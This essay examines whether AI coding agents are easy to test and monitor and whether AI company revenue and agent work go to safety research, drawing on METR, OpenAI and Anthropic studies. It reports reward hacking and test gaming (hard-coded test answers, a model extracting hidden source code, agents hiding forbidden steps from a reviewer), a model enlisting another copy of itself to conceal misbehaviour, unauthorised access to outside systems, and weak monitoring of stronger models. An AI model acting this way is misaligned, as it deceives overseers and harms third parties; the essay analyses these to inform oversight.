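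## Is coding easier to check and to monitor?

Defenders of Anthropic's bet can argue that software is a safer field than most for AI systems to work in alone. Tests show whether a program works, logs record what the agent did, and engineers can read each change before they accept it. Supervisors have much less evidence for judging the work of an agent that negotiates contracts.

The argument that coding is easier to check and monitor conflates three questions: whether people can test an agent's output, watch its actions, and know its purposes. Coding has an advantage in testing and probably a larger one in watching, although both shrink as agents write more code. It has very little advantage in revealing an agent's purposes.

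### A program that passes its tests

Suppose a shop charges $5 for delivery but delivers free on orders of $50 or more. An engineer asks an agent to program this rule and supplies two tests: delivery must cost $5 on a $20 order and nothing on an $80 order. The agent writes a program that makes delivery free only on orders above $50. Both tests pass, but a customer who spends exactly $50 pays $5 too much.

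A worse program might contain little more than the answers to the tests, charging $5 if the order is exactly $20 and nothing otherwise. This would pass too, and the shop would lose $5 on almost every small order. Extra tests at $30 and $50 would catch both mistakes, but real software accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone can list.

If the log shows that the agent opened the test file just before it wrote the second program, a reviewer has good reason to suspect that it copied the answers. But the reviewer can't tell from the log why it would have done so. The agent may have misunderstood the request, or its training may have taught it that copying answers earns a good score. The shop can fix the program either way, but the reason matters much more to anyone who wants to predict how the agent will behave on a job that has no tests.

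### How far to trust the tests

METR (2026) studied how often code that passes its tests is good enough to use. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's benchmark of real software bugs. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

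Some of their objections were about style. The more serious ones were that the change didn't fix the reported bug or that it broke something else. Style can also affect safety, because confusing code is harder for people to check.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't do better. They had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' at that time but had roughly caught up by June 2026, so a newer agent would probably do better. But the tests would still have given good and bad changes the same mark.

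Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. One set of tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't ask for.

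The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had often failed them. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. A test that rejects good code wastes effort but doesn't let anything harmful through. Still, three engineers had independently vetted every problem before OpenAI released the benchmark, so even careful people find it hard to write tests that match what a task requires.

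The more dangerous error, in which bad code passes, appears in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass, like the two delivery tests, were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to an AI-assisted review and 9.4% according to human engineers. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, which suggests that automated checkers are particularly likely to miss weak tests.

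Frontier models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests presumably explain some of those passes, and memorization may explain others. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning drew on the software's later release notes, which mentioned a requirement missing from the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

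A company can write better tests for its own software than these benchmarks have, and add one whenever something goes wrong. But programmers apparently often don't check code even when they easily could, and much everyday coding leaves little firm evidence that it worked. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and judged that people with at least intermediate knowledge of their task succeeded at least partly in 91–92% of sessions. They fully succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests or saved changes that matched the request, in only 28–33%. Many of the other sessions may have produced good software that someone tested later, but Anthropic couldn't observe what happened after a session ended.

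### Watching the agent at work

The same study supports the defence's claim that coding is easier to monitor. Anthropic's systems automatically record whether a session adds or deletes code, so the researchers could compare that record with Claude's reading of the transcripts. In more than 90% of the sessions that Claude classified as writing or modifying code, the automatic record also showed code changes. Few other kinds of work leave two independent records. An engineer can also see exactly which lines an agent changed and restore the old ones.

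Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is the best evidence that AI systems can do some of the monitoring. Those bugs had all got past the company's engineers, so the reviewer adds something to human review. But it would have missed the rest, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags code that is fine. Engineers soon stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. The test also covered code written by people, and when Claude reviews code written by Claude, it may miss the same mistakes it missed while writing.

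The growing volume of code is also a problem. Anthropic reported in June that engineers were merging eight times as much code. If each line is as likely as before to cause an incident, a reviewer that removes a third of the bugs still leaves more than five times as many as there used to be. The increase is smaller if Claude makes fewer mistakes per line than people do, but reviewers still have to improve a great deal to keep the number of incidents steady.

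Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict. The company can let its agents wait until people have read their work, or it can have AI systems do more of the reading. Competition pushes it towards the second option, which is faster. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. This is probably mostly because Claude makes fewer mistakes, but staff would also make fewer corrections if they checked its work less closely. Since Anthropic counts a session as successful only if it needed no corrections, less careful checking could make the agents look more successful.

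Outside the company, people already leave most of the details to the agent. In the sessions Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% about how to do it. Claude typically took about ten actions per instruction, and about 16 when it also made most of the planning decisions. The study left out work in which nobody gives instructions along the way, which is a substantial share of Claude Code's use and presumably the part people watch least.

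A company can use one model to monitor an agent, but this works less well when the agent is the stronger model. METR's February progress report (2026) summarises tests in which a monitoring model had to notice when an agent was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. This is a problem for a company's newest model, because no stronger model exists to monitor it.

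Faster research leaves less time for checking and monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to monitor everything in its AI development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's central estimate for October was about that pace, so the monitoring should already be in place.

In 2026, agents being tested at several companies, including Anthropic, reached real outside systems without authorisation. An agent's mistakes can therefore affect more than the copy of the software it is working on, and reading the log the next morning can't undo the harm.

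### What the agent is trying to do

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

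The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but any cheating it missed would still count as success, so even 11.3 hours might be too high. The episode does support the case for monitoring agents. The cheating attempts were successes if judged only by their scores, and METR could give the lowest figure only because it could see what the model had done.

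Inferring the model's purposes is harder. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the behaviour may result from the test rather than a lasting tendency. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found this reassuring on balance. Because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents, METR reasoned that it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A well-meaning model and one that successfully hides its aims would leave equally clean logs. METR thinks telling them apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary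 pre-release testing doesn't provide.

A defender can fairly answer that software is still a good place to investigate an agent's purposes, because researchers can give the agent the same programming task a thousand times and change one detail, such as whether anyone appears to be watching. They could hardly do that with an agent that manages a real hospital. But these experiments work only if the agent can't tell them from real work, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about being in an evaluation.

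### The same tests train the agents

Because code is easy to check, it is also easy to train on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. Easy checking, which defenders cite as a safeguard, is therefore also a cause of the rapid progress that worries critics. If Anthropic had concentrated on work that only experts can judge, its agents would have been harder to supervise, but they would probably also have improved more slowly and been less useful for building AI.

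Training on tests also makes the tests less useful as a safeguard. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at the delivery program and four pass, but one of the four just has the answers written into it. All four get the same score, so training reinforces copying the answers as strongly as writing a real solution. Over thousands of tasks, the model gets better at passing tests, mostly by programming better but partly by finding shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is what one might expect from such training, although METR doesn't say what caused it.

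A company can limit this damage by keeping some of its checks out of training. OpenAI does this with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR praised OpenAI for not training against it, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. OpenAI gives up a training signal but can better see what the model is doing. Anthropic could treat its automated reviewer the same way. If it rewarded Claude for code that the reviewer accepts, Claude might learn what the reviewer overlooks, and the reviewer's approval would be weaker evidence that the code is good.

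Code therefore doesn't have to become harder to oversee as agents improve. But if a company reserves some checks for oversight, it can't also use them to improve its next model, and a company in a close race has a strong reason to use every check for that purpose.

### Is AI research as easy to check?

The code that AI researchers write, such as the training program that Anthropic has Claude speed up, is about as easy to test as any other code. Research results are often harder to confirm. A team might find in an afternoon that a new training method improves a small model, but then need several weeks and a large share of its chips to find out whether the method works on a model a hundred times larger. It can't run the larger test for every promising idea, so it has to accept or drop most of them on partial evidence. Anthropic's agents had this problem when they studied how a weak model can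 supervise a stronger one. Their score was easy to verify but didn't establish whether the method would work on full-sized models.

No automatic test exists for whether a question was worth asking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its suite in November. One task was to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on tasks that a machine can check, some capabilities kept growing exponentially.

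The failure at designing evaluations matters especially for oversight, because a company that automates its research will need new ways to test the resulting models. METR's own researchers also had to read the proposals to find out that they were no good. That kind of checking is slow, and few people are qualified to do it.

If Naam is right that the gap between benchmarks and real research is widening, agents will take over research more slowly than measures such as Anthropic's capabilities index suggest, and people will have more time to prepare.

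However, the difficulty of checking research judgement doesn't protect anyone once agents become good at it. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, but suggests that this "research taste" may be just another skill that models eventually acquire. A model that had acquired it could propose a plausible research plan that nobody could test for months, and engineers would have to decide whether to follow the plan without anything like a test suite. The case for code as a safe starting point is therefore much stronger for the engineering that agents already do than for the research that Anthropic hopes they will do next.

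## Does the money, and the agents' work, go to safety?

Two defences of Anthropic's bet on coding agents don't depend on how easily people can check code. One is that selling the agents pays for safety research, and the other is that the agents can do some of that research. Both claims can be true and still be weak defences if the income and the agents do much more for capabilities than for safety.

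### Safety's share of the computing power

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, gives the best figures on the company's priorities. In the week from 13 to 20 July, 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Of the computing power that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety work.

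Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls the figures conservative, because it classified computing as capabilities work when it served safety and capabilities equally. But the 6% leaves out chips used to serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing is presumably lower. Anthropic also chose the week and the definitions, although it plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like this one. The share may have risen since July, because Anthropic began moving engineers from capabilities to safety and related work in the autumn.

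Safety research usually needs fewer chips than training a frontier model, so safety could get 6% of the chips but a much larger percentage of the staff. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the share of its staff or research budget that goes to safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" in a draft of its prospectus and said that it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety, but it gave no amount.

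Critics can point out that Anthropic spent almost 16 times as much research computing on other work as on safety. If extra income from coding agents follows the same pattern, 94 cents of each additional dollar for research computing will go to work that mainly improves capabilities. Defenders would answer that this money pays for a frontier model to study. That answer is reasonable only if the safety research needs such a model and couldn't use a smaller one.

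People also argue past each other because safety's total can rise while its share falls, as in this invented example.

| Research computing, in arbitrary units | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 100 | 300 |
| Safety's share | 6% | 4% |
| Safety work | 6 | 12 |
| Everything else | 94 | 288 |

Anthropic could double its safety research while tripling everything else, which would increase the total amount of safety research but reduce its share of the company's work. The total matters more if safety is a fixed list of problems to solve, but the share matters more if each new model brings new problems, because safety researchers then have to keep up with everyone else.

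Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within 12 months, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. If half of that went to research and 6% of the research computing went to safety, safety work would get about $2.1 billion. Donors would be unlikely to replace such a large sum every year, so that part of the defence holds. The claim that Anthropic gives safety enough of its growing resources is harder to defend on the published figures, and a single week of data can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

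### OpenAI counts workweeks

OpenAI has published a trend for staff time rather than chip use. Its documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the rise came from new hires and the rest from researchers who moved from other work. Growth picked up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

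The percentage is hard to interpret without a starting share. If safety had 5% of the workweeks in January and other work didn't change, its share would have been about 8.5% in September. If it started with 20%, it would have ended with 31%. Growth in other areas would make both final shares smaller. Since OpenAI counts documented work, some of the increase could come from better records.

It also counts only human effort. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by October, agents at OpenAI were working 5.7 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked, up from an earlier figure of half a day. If most of those agents worked on capabilities, safety's share of all the work could have fallen even while its share of the people rose.

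When a company slows one line of research, the freed computing power readily goes to other research, as OpenAI's response to its own accident shows. On 7 August, the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the transferred work was for safety, but it says researchers found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. Giving freed computing power to safety requires a separate decision.

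### What shareholders can and cannot do

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own proceeds at about $79.4 billion. Six companies that make chips or rent out computing power, including Nvidia and Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

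The new shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic go faster. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put safety ahead of profit, including by slowing down, without breaching their duty to shareholders.

They do much less to bring about such a decision. Public-benefit status sets no minimum for safety. The Trust could elect directors who would stop a dangerous training run, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. He thinks the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave, and that it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that shareholders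 have to trust the founders always to do right by humanity. People who never chose to invest have to trust them too.

The founders can face commercial pressure even without a shareholder vote. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the two share sales brought in about $105 billion more. The remaining roughly $658 billion has to come from future income or new investors, and equals almost ten years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

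The payments are spread over an unstated period, and revenue will probably grow. Anthropic also has more than three times what it owes within a year, so the offering has made a short delay easier to afford. A long delay would be harder to afford. Anthropic could use idle training chips for safety research or to serve customers, but it would still owe its suppliers the same amount, which it can pay only if sales keep growing fast. The founders and many employees would also lose money if investors disliked a slowdown, because they can't sell all their shares for months.

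According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in the prospectus that it would not pace development on its own, beyond letting in evaluators, and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further, promising to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". Eleven days later he announced the delay of at least six weeks to the next model. Anthropic therefore did more than it had told investors to expect. But it already had their money when it announced the delay, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do when it next needed to raise money.

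### Two experiments in automated safety research

The claim that agents can do safety research rests mainly on two experiments, both from Anthropic and its collaborators. In one, the April 2026 study of whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%.

The agents worked 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week, so the study compared a large effort with a small one. That imbalance matters little in practice, because the agents' time cost $18,000, or about $22.50 an hour, and a company can buy that much time whenever it likes. A more serious limit is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

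The scoring also made the problem easier than the real one. The experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could measure how much of the gap each method closed. People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves won't have those answers. The agents showed that they can search for methods very well when somebody can measure success, but not that they can solve the problem without that measurement.

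Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten known failures for which good measures already exist, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small open model, and wrote a short paper on the method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their findings and could build on one another's code.

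The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing one symptom. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed on each. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the three shares together. An ordinary average would give it 53%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

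The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate test, another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

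Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct contest. The people couldn't revise their idea after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. When scores are noisy, the best of 150 will look better than it is, because it owes its rank partly to luck. A researcher with 150 tries would surely have done better too, but would have taken far longer. Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

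The target models had about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), tiny by frontier standards. Teams of 12 agents then spent a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced the ten failures together. In an early test on a frontier model, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. Its alignment scores came close to those of the released model.

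That last test is probably the best evidence for the defence, since it involved one of Anthropic's own commercial models. But it covered only the ten listed failures, so a model could do well on it and still have other problems.

Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs, or about 38, and left those runs out. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. The reviewer was itself Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the same model could devise. If an agent cheats on a safety benchmark, its company can end up with a model that only appears to have improved.

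### When nobody can mark the answer

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines what could go wrong if a company relied on agents and human researchers to align each new generation of AI. It concentrates on research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice, rather than on deliberate sabotage by the agents or a failure to find any solution. If nobody found a solution, the company would at least know that it had failed, but with an undetected error it would wrongly believe that it had succeeded and go ahead.

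The danger comes from vague tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as judging whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help. Comparing the answers of fifty agents will expose many of their mistakes if those mistakes are unrelated, but if all the agents run on the same model and share its blind spot, they will agree on a wrong answer that looks confirmed.

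Chen and colleagues accept this distinction. They picked measurable failures partly because work on them is safer to automate, and they list supervising more capable systems among the tasks where success is hard to judge. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. That seems a sensible use of current agents, and it would save researchers a lot of time. People would still decide what to measure, which is where a mistake would do the most damage.

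### Does safety speed up more than capabilities?

Anthropic's agents speed up capabilities research too. In an earlier example, a dangerous capability was four years away and safety researchers needed six years to prepare. If capabilities research now goes twice as fast, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, the capability arrives in two years. Safety research would have to go three times as fast to finish the preparation in time.

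Safety research could speed up more than capabilities research if it depends more on labour and less on chips. Suppose agents multiply research labour by four while the number of chips stays the same. If labour and computing power matter equally to capabilities research, its pace doubles, because the square root of four is two. If labour has an exponent of 0.8 in safety research, instead of 0.5, the pace there rises by a factor of 4^0.8, or about three, and the preparation finishes just in time.

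That result depends on agents being equally useful in both fields. If they only double safety labour, because so many safety questions have no score, the pace of safety research rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The safety work then takes about three and a half years and finishes a year and a half late. The exponents are invented, but the example shows that the outcome depends most on how far safety research relies on chips and how much less useful agents are when nobody can score the work.

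On the first point, the evidence favours the defence. The April project was cheap. Chen and colleagues' methods needed half an hour on one chip, and they write that researchers' time is still the bottleneck in fixing known failures. Anthropic's agents also used twice as large a share of their computing for safety as the company did overall. This may only mean that safety teams run small experiments that suit agents, but it suggests that the agents' work isn't all going to capabilities. However, confirming that a method works at full scale takes many more chips, and safety's 6% could become a constraint there.

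The critics have the better evidence on whether the agents' work goes to safety. Agents do best on tasks with a clear score, and METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. At OpenAI, the researchers who credited agents with helping to develop ideas worked on pretraining, not safety, which is weak evidence that capabilities research gains more. Some safety work also can't start until a new model exists, and faster capabilities research shortens the time before the next model replaces it.

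The companies themselves don't claim that safety research is ahead. OpenAI wrote in September that an automated researcher could also do safety research, but that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. Anthropic warned investors that AI-assisted research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's warning is weaker evidence than Pachocki's judgement, because companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus, whereas he had no legal reason to publish his view.

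Nobody appears to have compared the pace of progress in safety with the pace in capabilities. METR estimated the pace of capabilities at Anthropic but not of safety. OpenAI's 77% figure measures how much effort went into safety, not the results. Chen and colleagues show what agents can do now but don't compare it with an earlier period.

Part of the difficulty is that safety has no accepted index like those for capabilities. Averaging the ten benchmarks from the August experiment would give a score, but it could rise just because models had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic concedes in its draft prospectus that models' awareness of its evaluations significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

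Companies could still publish more useful data than they do now. Anthropic could report its index of how much research Claude leads separately for safety and capabilities, which would at least show where automation is moving faster. It could also record how long its researchers take to go from discovering a failure in a frontier model to a fix that outside evaluators confirm, and report whether that time is shrinking as quickly as the time between models. This record would not cover failures that nobody has discovered.
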